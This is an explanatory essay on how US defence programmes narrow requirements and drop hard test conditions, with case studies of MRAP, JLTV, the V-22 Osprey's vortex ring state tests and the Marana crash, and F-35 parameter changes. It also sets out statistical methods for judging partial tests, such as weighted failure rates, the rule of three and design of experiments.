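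DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016) describes a similar experience with the Army's ground sensors for infantry brigades. The key parameters for some of the sensors required only that the pictures show recognisable human faces at specified distances, and set no detection range or probability of detection. The parameters also did not account for an enemy looking for the equipment. When soldiers tried the sensors against a capable opposing force, the opponents could easily spot the large antennas that sent the pictures back. Many of the sensors met their parameters but were of no use to soldiers, and the Army cancelled the unnecessary parts of the programme.

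Poorly chosen parameters can also count against a good system. The Virginia-class submarine missed two of its key thresholds in operational testing. DOT&E still judged it effective because it performed at least as well as the older Los Angeles class in every mission area.

### A bomb smaller than the enemy's: MRAP

Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs) are armoured vehicles that the US military bought in a hurry to protect crews from roadside bombs and mines in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their key parameter did concern the mission, because it set the size of the explosive charge, under or beside the vehicle, that the crew had to be protected from.

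The programme office planned to test only with charges of the size set by the threshold requirement. According to DOT&E, these were smaller than bombs already known in the places where the vehicles were going. The military had records of the larger bombs, so the low threshold was not a forecasting error. DOT&E doesn't say why the threshold was so low, though haste may have played a part.

DOT&E insisted on testing with charges that matched those documented in combat. These tests revealed serious weaknesses and showed that some versions of the vehicle protected their crews much better than others. The gap grew as the charges got bigger.

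A test at the threshold would be bad at finding such differences. Suppose the required charge is 10 units, one vehicle protects its crew up to 11 and another up to 20. Both pass at 10, and a buyer looking at the results would consider them equal. If the enemy uses 15, only one of the crews is safe. (The numbers are invented; DOT&E's summary doesn't give the real sizes.)

Gilmore's office reported the findings at once to commanders in the field and Pentagon leaders, despite resistance from the Army. The programme office then developed design changes for vehicles already in use and for later production, and units changed their tactics. The Army and the Marine Corps also considered the differences when they chose which versions to keep. In Gilmore's final annual report, DOT&E says it believes that this probably saved lives, but the office was judging its own work, and the Army might give a different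 account. Still, the design changes strongly suggest that the larger charges revealed something important.

### Climate categories

People who write requirements often specify climate by choosing a category from a standard. The US Army's climate regulation and MIL-STD-810, the American military standard for environmental testing, divide land climates into hot, basic, cold and severe cold. The basic category covers air temperatures from about −32 °C to 43 °C. The hot category extends to 49 °C, and severe cold to −51 °C. Basic is the normal starting point for general-purpose equipment, so a buyer who expects to use the equipment in a desert or the far north has to ask for a hotter or colder category. Britain's Defence Standard 00-035 also uses climate categories, including separate ones for hot, intermediate and cold seas.

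A moderate default makes sense because special lubricants, heaters and extra cooling cost money, and most equipment will never be exposed to temperatures near −51 °C. But the default also applies when nobody has considered where the equipment will be used. Someone reading the finished document can't tell whether the author chose "basic" after studying where the equipment would go or just left it unchanged.

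Even a requirement that names the right climate category can leave out hard conditions, because heat and cold affect some tasks more than others. Developmental testers found that fuel in the P-8A's main tanks overheated on the ground and in low-level flight, which reduced the crew's time over the search area in hot weather. In cold weather, poor heating in the weapons bay limited how high and how far the aircraft could carry torpedoes. A standard can supply the air temperature for such a test, but someone who knows how crews hunt submarines has to add the hours at low altitude.

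### The case for narrow requirements

Jones, the head of the Navy, defended the Type 45's temperature limit on grounds of cost. He accepted that the ship could not operate everywhere on every day of the year, but said that one able to operate "in all conditions at all times of the year in all places" would be extremely poor value for money. His position is reasonable, because a navy with a fixed budget can buy more ships if each one doesn't have to perform at its best on the hottest afternoon in the Gulf.

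A requirement is also of little use if nobody can test it. In 2012 DOT&E reviewed the draft requirements for a new US Navy radar for tracking aircraft and missiles. Several of them were probabilities, and to verify one, the Navy would have needed hundreds of targets imitating ballistic and anti-ship missiles. DOT&E suggested measuring quantities such as time and range instead, and the Navy adopted something similar. Testers learn little from each trial if they record only a pass or a fail, whereas a measured distance also shows how close the result was. Gilmore estimated that such measures cut the size of a test by at least half. The Navy got a smaller test and kept the capability it wanted, so when a test threatens to become unwieldy, it is often better to change the measure than to drop conditions.

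Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief of acquisition, made a different case for the P-8A before Congress in January 2014. He called DOT&E's critical report "factually correct", but said it should have acknowledged that "this was the plan". The Navy would first field an aircraft that could hunt submarines in a local area, then add sensors and computing power for wide-area search within a few years. He said the features already on board were working as expected, and that a "deficiency" meant only that the aircraft could not yet do certain things.

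Staged delivery makes sense when the first stage is useful and the users know what is missing. Crews get an aircraft years earlier, and engineers learn from its use. But Kendall's defence explains only why the aircraft couldn't yet search wide areas, not why none of the key parameters required it to find a submarine in a local area. DOT&E knew about the plan, since its earlier report on the aircraft had described the postponement. Meanwhile the Navy had sent six P-8As to Japan, where it expected them to search for Chinese submarines.

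### Lowering the number for the JLTV

DOT&E has also supported lowering a requirement. The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV), a light military truck, was first required to average 4,500 miles between failures serious enough to stop a mission. That was far more than comparable vehicles such as the Humvee had to achieve, and it would have been very difficult to reach. After DOT&E and others commented on what was practical and what missions needed, the users' representatives lowered the requirement to 2,400 miles. DOT&E supported the new figure because the mission clearly justified it and testers could verify it in a reasonable time.

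If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance that a vehicle drives *d* miles without one is e^(−d/M), where M is the average distance between failures. To show with the Army's usual 80 percent confidence that this average is at least M, the test vehicles must together cover about 1.61 × M miles without a failure, because e^(−1.61) is about 0.2. If there is one failure, the total rises to about 2.99 × M.

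| | M = 4,500 miles | M = 2,400 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing a 100-mile trip without a mission failure | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Test miles needed with no failures | about 7,200 | about 3,900 |
| Test miles needed with one failure | about 13,500 | about 7,200 |

The 100-mile trip is only an illustration, and a real test would allow for more failures. Still, it looks sensible to cut the length of the test almost in half in exchange for raising the risk of a breakdown on such a trip from about 2 percent to 4 percent.

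### Telling a sound reduction from an omission

The JLTV decision lowered the truck's reliability requirement from 4,500 miles, but nothing in DOT&E's account suggests that it changed where the truck had to drive. If the users' representatives had kept 4,500 miles but counted only miles on paved roads, the requirement would have looked tougher than the one they adopted, and the Army would have learned less about the truck. Removing a condition is harder for readers of the document to notice than lowering a number, because the number can stay the same or even go up.

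The reason for choosing a figure also matters. The JLTV's figure was based on mission needs as well as on what testers could verify, and the change came early in the programme, not after poor results. The difficulty of testing a condition doesn't show whether users will meet it. The MRAP threshold is more clearly flawed, because the people in charge had evidence that users would meet larger bombs. It might still have served as a minimum for accepting a vehicle, provided that somebody also tested the larger charges and told the crews the results.

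Users need to know the limit and be able to plan around it. A commander who knows that a P-8A can search only a local area can send more aircraft or use other sensors. The Type 45's heat limit was harder to plan around, because a captain can allow for losing a few knots in hot weather but not for a sudden loss of electrical power. Jones's argument about value for money therefore works only if the ship loses performance gradually, which the Type 45 did not do at first.

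When a limit depends on a forecast, somebody also has to check the forecast. BAE's operating profile may have been reasonable when it was written, but by 2016 the Navy had a Type 45 in the Gulf almost continuously. If the specification had recorded how many days a year the ships were expected to spend in the Gulf, a planner could have compared that number with the deployment schedule and asked the engineers what would happen. Leahy told the committee that the specified conditions for the Navy's new aircraft carriers and the Type 26 frigate are "very representative" of the Gulf.

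## How hard conditions are cut from requirements and test plans during development

The JLTV's users lowered its reliability figure early in the programme. Later changes deserve more suspicion, because by then managers know which tests the system will probably fail and how far behind schedule the programme is. The V-22 Osprey is a well-documented example. One audit lists the tests, waivers and requirements that its managers changed before a fatal crash.

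### Cuts to the V-22's flight tests

The V-22 is a tiltrotor, an aircraft with a large rotor on each wingtip. The engines and rotors sit in pods called nacelles. The V-22 hovers like a helicopter when the nacelles are upright and flies like a propeller aeroplane when they are tilted forward. Bell and Boeing developed it, and the Marine Corps wanted it to replace ageing helicopters that carried troops into landing zones.

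GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter and briefing for the Secretary of Defense, describes how an aircraft's test programme shrank. Development flights began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. The aircraft needed modifications and a lot of unplanned maintenance, and testers found they needed additional tests. Managers restructured the programme several times, extending flying, lengthening the intervals between maintenance, moving some work to a simulator and deleting some tests.

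One block of V-22 tests covered flying qualities, meaning how the aircraft responds to its pilot. The original plan had 103 test conditions, which combined different descent rates, speeds and weights. Some were meant to investigate vortex ring state, a loss of lift that can happen in a steep, slow descent. Managers cut the plan to 49 conditions to save time and money, and crews flew only 33 of those. The 16 they didn't fly were for a heavy aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 knots, speeds that a V-22 full of Marines passes through as it slows to a hover over a landing zone.

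Managers also postponed the tests that map unsafe combinations of height and speed until after the operational evaluation, the V-22's main operational test.

### Waivers and changed requirements

Before the operational evaluation could start, the programme's managers asked for 21 waivers.

| Reason for the waiver | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft could not meet a threshold | 9 | flying in icing, air combat manoeuvres, refuelling in flight, troops sliding down a rope from the cabin door |
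| Testers had already found a serious deficiency | 11 | poor cargo handling, inadequate outside lights for formation flying with night-vision goggles |
| The aircraft missed a test criterion | 1 | too many failures and false alarms |

The Navy's inspection board let the aircraft into the evaluation because there were plans to fix the serious deficiencies. During the evaluation, flight clearances added more limits. Crews could not fly in icing, unmodified aircraft had to stay 25 nautical miles from lightning, and aircraft in formation had to keep at least 250 feet apart.

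Because of a waiver for icing, nobody tested the V-22 in ice. DOT&E took this and other waivers into account when it judged the evaluation, and reported that several had limited the test.

Critical operational issues are the questions that an operational test has to answer. The V-22's 1995 test plan had seven about the aircraft's effectiveness, and the 1999 revision had four. The revision left out amphibious operations, work with Marine expeditionary units trained for special operations, and work with the other armed services. GAO gives no reason for dropping them. Crews apparently still flew from ships during the evaluation, so managers may have moved some of these questions under other headings.

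The requirements document changed too. The permitted distance for a short take-off on land rose from 500 feet to 3,000, and the number of oxygen stations on board fell from seven to four. After a change like this, a manager doesn't need a waiver for an aircraft that misses the original requirement. An aircraft that used 2,000 feet of runway would have failed before, but now it passes and there is no record of a failure.

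The Secretary of Defense later appointed a Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which reported in 2001. It found that the aircraft had met all 13 key performance parameters in the evaluation, including those for range, speed and payload, but was not ready for operational use, mainly because it was unreliable and hard to maintain.

### Vortex ring state

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft sinks quickly with little forward speed, air also flows up past the rotor. As this upward flow nears the speed of the air being pushed down, the rotor starts to recirculate the same air in a ring and loses lift. Adding power makes the loss worse. Helicopter pilots usually feel a strong vibration first, and if they are high enough, they can escape by lowering the nose to gain forward speed.

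The speed of the air through a hovering rotor gives a rough idea of the descent rate at which this happens. That speed is about √(W/2ρ), a textbook formula in which W is the weight carried by each square metre of rotor and ρ is the density of air. Paul Lewis of *Flight International* put the V-22's weight per square metre at 97 kilograms, or about 950 newtons. With ρ at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, its downwash moves at about 20 metres per second, or 3,900 feet per minute. A Black Hawk helicopter carries less than half as much weight per square metre, so its downwash moves at less than 2,800 feet per minute.

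A V-22 should therefore have to sink faster than a typical helicopter before it gets into trouble. But its small rotors also let it reach a high descent rate sooner. In a simulator, test pilots flying level at 40 knots pulled the thrust lever all the way back, and within three seconds the aircraft was sinking at more than 3,000 feet per minute.

Unlike a single-rotor helicopter, an aircraft with two rotors side by side can lose lift on one rotor while the other keeps it, and the aircraft then rolls towards the weaker side. According to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, just turning the nose near the edge of vortex ring state could cause this, because the turn tilts one rotor back and the other forward. If the pilot or the automatic stabiliser tries to correct the roll, it can get worse.

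The programme's safety analysts foresaw part of the problem in 1995, when they recorded loss of rotor lift as a potentially catastrophic but unlikely hazard. They didn't mention that the aircraft might roll, and the only safeguard they listed was training. The flight manual warned pilots not to descend faster than 800 feet per minute when flying below 40 knots. These were helicopter limits, which Marine students learned in basic training.

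Before the crash, test pilots checked that the 800-foot limit was safe. They flew ten test points below 40 knots, all above 10,000 feet so that they would have room to recover. The most severe were 1,700 feet per minute at 8 knots and 1,600 at 40 knots. The operational testers said that the limit would be acceptable for their evaluation, and the Navy's aviation command decided not to continue. Nobody had looked for the descent rate at which vortex ring state would begin, or for any signs that might warn a pilot. (The panel doesn't say how these ten points relate to the 33 conditions in GAO's count.)

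### The crash at Marana

In April 2000, during the operational evaluation, two V-22s approached an airfield at Marana, Arizona, in formation at night. The leader had a tailwind and had started down late, so he was descending faster than normal. The pilot of the second aircraft began tilting his nacelles 11 seconds after the leader and struggled to hold his position. His aircraft climbed briefly and then sank at more than 3,900 feet per minute. He lost control at about 300 feet, while flying at 40 knots and still sinking at more than 2,000 feet per minute. The aircraft rolled and hit the ground upside down, killing 19 Marines.

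The military's legal investigation concluded that the high descent rate and low speed had most likely caused vortex ring state, a stall of the rotor blades, or both. It listed poor coordination by the lead crew as a contributing factor.

The Panel to Review the V-22 Program also found that a wording error in the manual had put the 800-foot warning under "settling with power", a less dangerous problem in which the engines can't supply enough power, and that the manual had nothing on vortex ring state. Pilots also call vortex ring state "power settling". The Army and the Navy use these two phrases in opposite senses, and the engineer who wrote the Navy's warning had trained as an Army pilot. The crew exceeded a published limit, but the panel doubted that they understood the danger.

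### What the missing tests might have found

GAO argued that the original tests "would have provided considerable knowledge" of how the V-22 flies, especially where it can suddenly lose control. Programme officials disputed this, telling Lewis that the first plan had covered every contingency and that they had changed it as data came in, as every development programme does. One source said that they had found nothing to suggest that the V-22 was "any more susceptible to vortex ring state than any other aircraft", and didn't expect to.

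By then, test pilots had begun to explore vortex ring state. In 57 test events after the Marana crash, they fully entered it seven times, always below 40 knots and while descending at 2,600 to 3,900 feet per minute, close to what the rough formula predicts. They also seemed to get less warning than pilots get in most helicopters. In December 2000 a second V-22 crashed, in North Carolina, after a hydraulic leak and a software fault, and the grounding that followed stopped the descent tests.

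The V-22 flew again on 29 May 2002, according to DOT&E. Dedicated descent tests started that November. Carroll wrote in the Navy announcement *V-22 Starts High Rate of Descent Testing* that the first phase would clear the existing 800-foot limit and the second would explore beyond it. A test aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute and flying at 16 knots entered vortex ring state, and the pilot flew out of it by tilting the nacelles forward. Lewis reported that between 30 and 40 knots, the aircraft began to roll at descent rates of 2,500 to 4,000 feet per minute. A programme official later told FlightGlobal that the team had found the boundary and set a buffer zone with a "huge margin" of safety.

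These results partly support the programme. The 800-foot limit was well clear of the danger, and the V-22 doesn't seem to enter vortex ring state more easily than a helicopter, but it behaves differently once there. DOT&E wrote that testers had known vortex ring state was possible, but that the violent change in attitude "was not expected". Navy and Marine helicopters had six recorded vortex ring state accidents from 1988 to early 2001. Five were hard landings with some damage, and one destroyed the aircraft. A crew whose aircraft rolls upside down at 300 feet is much less likely to survive.

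The cut tests might not have revealed the roll. GAO doesn't list the descent rates in the original 103 conditions, and crews who flew the 16 missing ones at, say, 1,500 feet per minute might have noticed nothing. Even if they had discovered the roll, someone would still have had to put a warning in the manual and teach it to pilots. So the missing tests can't be the only cause of the crash, and may not have been a cause at all. But testers did stop at 1,600 feet per minute at 40 knots, and a crew in a realistic exercise went beyond that.

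Developmental testing also included little formation flying, although the Marines planned to use V-22s in groups. Testers had flown in formation only four times before the evaluation, for a total of 11.7 hours. Pilots reported two other unexplained rolls in formation during the evaluation, and investigators could not rule out disturbed air from the lead aircraft as a factor at Marana. DOT&E then asked for tests with several heavily loaded V-22s flying close together, as they would in an assault.

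In defence of the programme, DOT&E noted that developers of other military rotorcraft had also left this region unexplored and relied on limits that were not specific to their aircraft. That practice had worked tolerably well for helicopters, but the V-22's developers applied it to an aircraft that loses control in a different way.

### The F-35: an unchanged number with easier assumptions

Managers can also keep the number in a requirement but change the assumptions behind it. This happened in 2012 with the F-35, an American fighter. The F-35A uses ordinary runways, the F-35B can take off from a short deck and land vertically, and the F-35C flies from large aircraft carriers.

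The F-35A's combat radius is the distance it can fly to a target and still return. The required minimum was 590 nautical miles, but by 2011 the estimate had fallen to 584. According to the Department of Defense, combat radius was the only key performance parameter the aircraft was on course to miss.

On 14 February 2012, the council of senior officers that approved requirements changed the calculation to use the aircraft's optimum speed and altitude, as measured in tests, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for 2011, an official report to Congress. On this basis the F-35A exceeded "the original, unchanged KPP value" (KPP stands for key performance parameter). *Pentagon relaxes two F-35 performance targets* (Cox, 2012) cited a trade-press report that put the new estimate at 613 nautical miles. A year later, the department's next SAR put it at 603.

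If the 613 figure is right, the aircraft gained 5 percent in range without changes to its engine or fuel tanks. The new assumption is reasonable for an unobstructed flight over open sea, but a pilot who flies low to avoid radar or goes around a storm will use more fuel. The report to Congress doesn't state the old assumptions, so a reader can't tell which conditions the council removed.

The council also lengthened the F-35B's permitted take-off run from 550 to 600 feet, for a better reason. The old limit assumed that four aircraft would line up on deck and launch together, as the Marines had once planned for an older jet. They now launch at most two at a time, which leaves more deck to use. According to the report, meeting the old limit would have required a stronger engine or a much lighter aircraft, but its own table still estimates a take-off run of 544 feet, which would have met it.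 The table may have been out of date, since it still gives the F-35A's radius as 584 nautical miles.

Later that year, the programme announced that it intended to lower some performance figures outright. DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* records that the F-35A's sustained turn would fall from 5.3 g to 4.6 g, and that it could take 8 seconds longer to accelerate from Mach 0.8 to Mach 1.2. At a given speed, the rate of a level turn is proportional to √(n² − 1), where n is the number of g, so the new turn would be about 14 percent slower. FlightGlobal reported changes for the other versions, including 43 extra seconds for the F-35C to accelerate, and quoted an experienced officer who expected "a big tactical impact".

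DOT&E gives only the results of flight evaluations as the reason for these reductions, so the programme seems to have based the new figures on what the aircraft could do. The JLTV's figure, by contrast, came partly from what its missions needed. The reductions were still easier to notice than the change to the combat radius, which left the threshold at 590.

### Why managers put off difficult tests

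GAO saw the V-22 as part of a wider pattern, which its *Best Practices* (2000) had compared with commercial practice. If a weapon fails a test, the programme looks less attractive and may lose funding. Managers therefore have "incentives to postpone difficult tests" and to limit open discussion of the results. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program similarly wrote that tests had become "a report card for possible program cutbacks or cancellations", and that engineers no longer did enough testing simply to explore a design.

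A manager's interests can differ from the government's. Suppose a hard test has a 30 percent chance of exposing a flaw, and Congress will cut the programme's budget by $200 million if it does and leave the budget unchanged if it doesn't. By running the test this year, the manager can expect to lose 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million. Suppose also that fixing the flaw before production would save the government $500 million, so the test is worth $150 million to it on average. The manager still has a reason to delay the test, especially if somebody else will be in charge by the time it is run.

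Delaying a design change costs more once a system is in production. The V-22 was already in low-rate production when it crashed at Marana, and its contracts required the government to pay for any design changes. The panel also noted that the programme had no financial reserve and that extra money took about two years to arrive, so a manager who found a flaw early might have had no money to fix it. The panel wanted a protected reserve, which would probably make managers less afraid of bad results.

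Managers may also postpone hard conditions without meaning to hide anything. By the end of November 2012, F-35 test teams had flown 18 percent more flights than planned for the year but had completed only 4,711 of the year's 6,497 planned test points, each a measurement in specified conditions. On the F-35A, for example, a limit on using the afterburner kept pilots from flying some of the fastest and highest points, and unexpected loads on the weapons-bay doors held up others. The teams filled the time with points from later years, so they had completed 5 percent more points in total than the programme's schedule required.

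Flying the available test points was sensible, because the aircraft would otherwise have sat on the ground. DOT&E published both sets of figures, but anyone who saw only the total would have thought the programme was ahead of schedule when some of its hardest points had not been flown. If money had run out then, the untested conditions would have been disproportionately difficult ones.

Even managers with no conflict of interest can see the saving from dropping a condition more easily than the harm, because they know what a week of flights costs but not what those flights would have found. In 2013 DOT&E wrote that removing conditions was usually the first way programmes tried to save on testing, and called it "a false economy". DOT&E's job is to ask for more tests, so its view is hardly neutral. But it also pointed out that testing takes only a small share of a programme's budget, so cutting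 it can't save much.

### Conditions that are too dangerous or expensive to stage

Some conditions are missing from tests because nobody can create them safely. A warship's last defence against an anti-ship missile works at close range, so to test it realistically, the Navy has to fire something like a missile at the ship. If the defences fail, the missile hits the ship, and even if they work, the wreckage may keep moving towards it. The Navy therefore can't do most such tests with a crew aboard.

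The Navy uses an old, remote-controlled ship, the Self-Defense Test Ship, which carries the real radars, weapons and combat systems of some other ships. DOT&E reported in 2013 that tests on this ship had exposed critical problems in the defences of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships that testers would not have found without it. The Navy had since corrected many of these faults. DOT&E wanted a similar ship for the next version of the Navy's main destroyer, to test how its new radar and combat system would handle several missiles arriving at once.

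The existing test ship is now near the end of its service life. DOT&amp;E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, which covers 2025, says that the Navy will need a replacement to test its future combat systems. It lists many other shortages:

- Modern weapons travel further than the airspace over the test ranges allows.
- The Navy has no mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, which anti-submarine crews may have to hunt.
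- Its supersonic target drone can't copy the evasive manoeuvres or steep dives of some real missiles.
- The Army has no fighter aircraft of its own to play the enemy in air defence tests, because the ones it used have moved elsewhere.
- Recent programmes for shipboard electronic warfare, the equipment that detects and jams enemy radars, had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.

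DOT&E doesn't rank these shortages or estimate how much each one has weakened a particular test. The list is partly a request for money. An ideal range would copy every enemy weapon, which no country can afford. Shortages like these affect test plans years in advance. A planner who knows that no suitable submarine target exists may leave the condition out of the draft. It would be better to include it and mark it as untestable for now, because that would give DOT&E and Congress a reason to pay for the target.

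### When simulation can replace a test

Testers usually simulate conditions they can't stage, and for some conditions simulation is the best option available. No American range has enough realistic radars and missile launchers to imitate the first night of a war with a major power, and some equipment is too secret to switch on where others might detect it. DOT&E therefore supports a shared simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment, and wants the Navy and Air Force to add more weapons and threats to it.

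A simulation can replace a live test if someone has compared it with the real system in similar conditions and the results agreed. It helps to include as much of the real equipment as possible in the simulation. On Ariane 5, for example, feeding artificial signals to real inertial units would have exposed the fault that the software models missed. It also helps if engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate how the system will behave between measured points.

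The V-22's simulator only partly met this standard. It showed how quickly a pilot could build up a dangerous descent rate but, as GAO quotes from the Navy's evaluation report, it "did not replicate this loss of controlled flight regime", so pilots could not see what happened next. The Navy's inspectors also worried that the contractor's model had too little data for autorotation, an unpowered descent in which the passing air keeps the rotors turning. Managers had proposed reducing the number of flights by using simulators more.

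Engineers need flight data to build and check a model, so if managers cancel flights in a difficult region and use the model instead, they are relying on it where nobody has checked it. The model will still produce a clean-looking result for every condition. If a table of results doesn't separate flights from simulated runs, it can look complete, and the missing flights are harder to notice than if their cells were blank.

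Close-in missile defence has the same difficulty. According to DOT&E, simulations had failed to reproduce the results of many of the live tests on the unmanned ship. The Navy would not have known this from simulations alone, so it needs some live tests even if it plans to do most of the work on computers. The live tests show where the model is reliable, and the model can then cover many more combinations than the Navy could afford to stage. The number of live tests needed is partly a question of statistics.

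A model of an enemy weapon has a further weakness, because engineers usually can't measure the real weapon and have to rely on intelligence about it. DOT&E also warns that rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated models of them. With two validated models, the Navy can run thousands of simulated attacks in different weather and from different directions, and learn a good deal about how its jammers handle those two threats. The jammers would still be untested against a missile with a different kind of radar.

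## What a test of some conditions can show about the rest

Test plans leave out conditions for many reasons, such as to save money or because there are no realistic targets. The remaining tests are still useful, and simple arithmetic shows how much we can learn from them about a system's performance in use.

### One failure rate from several conditions

A system's failure rate in use is an average over its operating conditions, weighted by how often each one occurs:

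failure rate in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here w is the share of use that takes place in a condition, and p is the failure rate in that condition. The shares add up to 1.

A hypothetical delivery drone fails if it doesn't get its parcel to the customer. Its makers have tested it by day but never at night in snow.

| Condition | Share of use (w) | Failure rate (p) | w × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.60 | 2% | 1.2% |
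| Overcast day | 0.25 | 4% | 1.0% |
| Night and snow | 0.15 | not tested | unknown |

Failures in the two tested conditions occur on 2.2 percent of all flights, and those conditions make up 85 percent of use, so the makers report a failure rate of 2.2/0.85, or 2.6 percent. That is correct for daytime flights. For all flights, the rate is 2.2 percent plus 0.15 times the unknown failure rate at night in snow. The total is 2.2 percent if the drone never fails in those conditions and 17.2 percent if it always does. If it fails on 40 percent of those flights, the total is 8.2 percent, more than three times the reported figure.

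Anyone who applies the 2.6 percent to all flights assumes that the drone also fails 2.6 percent of the time at night in snow, which would make a snowy night easier than an overcast day. If a snowy night is at least as hard as an overcast day, the total failure rate is at least 2.8 percent (2.2 + 0.15 × 4), so the reported figure is too low, whatever the exact rate is.

The formula also shows whether the missing test matters for a particular decision. A customer who can accept a failure rate of 20 percent doesn't need it, but one who can accept only 5 percent needs to know whether the drone fails on fewer than about 19 percent of its flights at night in snow, because (5 − 2.2)/0.15 is 18.7. An engineer may be able to judge that without knowing the exact rate.

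The share of flights in each condition can change while the drone stays the same. Suppose the makers sell it in a northern town where half of all flights take place at night in snow, and the true failure rate for those flights is 40 percent. The other half still fail 2.6 percent of the time, so the overall failure rate rises to 21.3 percent. Real test plans have gaps of this kind. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office often approved test documents that year with reservations, and one common reservation was that they didn't cover enough of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical conditions.

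An average can also hide failures in conditions that testers included. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* describes a targeting system that lets Navy helicopters fire missiles at fast small boats from a safe distance. Testers tried it against different boats, in different seas and daylight. The average over all trials suggested that the system met its requirements, but a more detailed statistical analysis showed that it clearly failed them in some conditions. This gave its developers a specific weakness to fix.

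### What a run without failures proves

If testers run n trials and see no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1 percent.

The rule comes from the chance of getting n successes in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for a system with failure rate p. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n. A drone that fails on 1 percent of flights has only a 4.9 percent chance of completing 300 flights without a failure, so a perfect run is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The 1,609 detections in a row that the Army's sensor would have needed come from the same calculation at 80 percent confidence.

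The limit applies only to the conditions that testers sampled. It also assumes that the trials are independent, and 300 flights in the same afternoon's weather would not be. Suppose a better drone has no failures by day, and its testers divide the daytime flights between clear and overcast days in the same proportions as in use. If the testers make no flights at night in snow, the failure rate in those conditions could still be anything up to 100 percent.

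| Daytime flights | Flights at night in snow | Limit for daytime | Limit for night and snow | Limit for all flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 100% | 15.9% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 100% | 15.1% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 100% | 15.0% |
| 270 | 30 | 1.1% | 10% | 2.4% |

Flying a hundred times as often by day lowers the overall limit by less than one percentage point. Moving 30 of the original 300 flights to snowy nights lowers it by more than 13 points, provided that none of them fails. (The last row combines two separate limits, so the confidence that both are right is at least 90 percent, not 95.)

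Discovering a serious flaw takes even fewer trials. If the drone fails 40 percent of the time at night in snow, six flights in those conditions have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure, because the chance that all six succeed is 0.6^6, or just under 0.05.

DOT&E's *FY16 Introduction* uses the example of a combat helmet to show that repeated trials become less informative. The first shot that fails to penetrate is informative, and the next few show whether it was a fluke, but an eleventh adds little. Ten shots without a penetration put the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the penetration rate at 26 percent, and an eleventh lowers it to 24 percent.

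Good test results also apply only to the version of the product that testers tried. The maker of the Enhanced Combat Helmet proposed an engineering change to increase production. According to DOT&E, bullets then penetrated too many of the helmets in testing, and the manufacturer had to use a different material for the shell.

### Spreading a few trials over many conditions

Repeated trials in one condition soon become less useful, so testers need a way to spread a limited number of trials over many conditions. Design of experiments is a set of statistical methods for doing this. Testers first list the factors, or variables that might affect performance, and choose a few levels of each to try. For the drone, the factors could be light, weather, wind, parcel size and landing site. With three levels of each, there are 243 (3⁵) possible combinations.

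Testers could start from an easy flight and change one factor at a time. This takes 11 flights, one for the starting point and two for each factor, but it can miss an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose the drone fails on 2 percent of flights on clear days, 5 percent on clear nights and 6 percent on snowy days. If testers added the two increases to the starting rate, they would predict 9 percent for snowy nights. The real figure could be 40 percent if, for example, the drone navigates by camera in daylight and by laser in the dark, and snow blocks the laser.

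A better plan covers every pair of levels at least once. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair of factors has nine combinations of levels, which makes 90 in all. Changing one factor at a time covers only 50 of them. The following plan also takes 11 flights and covers all 90:

| Flight | Light | Weather | Wind | Parcel | Landing site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | calm | small | field |
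| 2 | day | overcast | breeze | large | garden |
| 3 | dusk | clear | breeze | medium | roof |
| 4 | night | overcast | calm | medium | garden |
| 5 | dusk | snow | breeze | small | garden |
| 6 | dusk | overcast | gusts | medium | field |
| 7 | day | snow | gusts | medium | roof |
| 8 | night | clear | gusts | large | garden |
| 9 | dusk | snow | calm | large | roof |
| 10 | night | overcast | gusts | small | roof |
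| 11 | night | snow | breeze | large | field |

This plan never combines night, snow and gusts, so it would miss a fault that needs all three. A single flight is also weak evidence about a failure rate, since a drone that fails on 40 percent of snowy nights would still have a 60 percent chance of passing flight 11. Testers therefore repeat trials and calculate the plan's statistical power, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. If the drone fails flight 11, they need more flights to find out which factors were responsible.

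Testers also need to keep factors from changing together. If every night flight carries a large parcel, nobody can tell whether the darkness or the parcel caused a failure. This is one reason DOT&E rejects uncontrolled "free play" in operational tests. It wants testers to set the conditions deliberately and then let the crews and their opponents react as they would in combat.

A good test design can reduce the number of trials without dropping a condition altogether. For the F-35's operational test, the planners included moving ground targets in only two kinds of mission, close air support and a type of armed reconnaissance. DOT&E explains that this let them assess the radar's moving-target functions without including such targets in every mission. The design assumes that the radar works in much the same way on other missions, which is reasonable for a single piece of equipment.

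### What is lost when a factor is held constant

Suppose the drone's makers decide to test the drone only by day and in calm air. Three factors remain, with 27 combinations. The makers could test all 27 and truthfully report that they had tested every combination in the plan, although the plan covers only a ninth of the original 243.

They would learn nothing about the effects of darkness or wind, or about any interaction that involves either one, which includes seven of the ten pairs of factors. If snow is harmless by day and dangerous at night, these 27 flights would make snow appear harmless.

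Sometimes it makes sense to hold a factor constant. A manufacturer that sells the drone only for indoor use can ignore the wind. Earlier trials may also provide good evidence that a factor has no effect, provided that testers varied the other important factors in them, but the expense of varying a factor isn't evidence of this.

### Combat experience as evidence

The KC-130J is a tanker and transport aircraft that can also support ground troops. A kit called Harvest HAWK lets its crew fire laser-guided missiles. The kit was deployed to combat in 2010 to meet an urgent need, without a formal operational test. When the Navy later updated it with a new targeting sensor and operator station, it proposed a limited test with only a few end-to-end live firings. DOT&E asked for a larger test, and the Navy refused, saying that combat had already proved the system.

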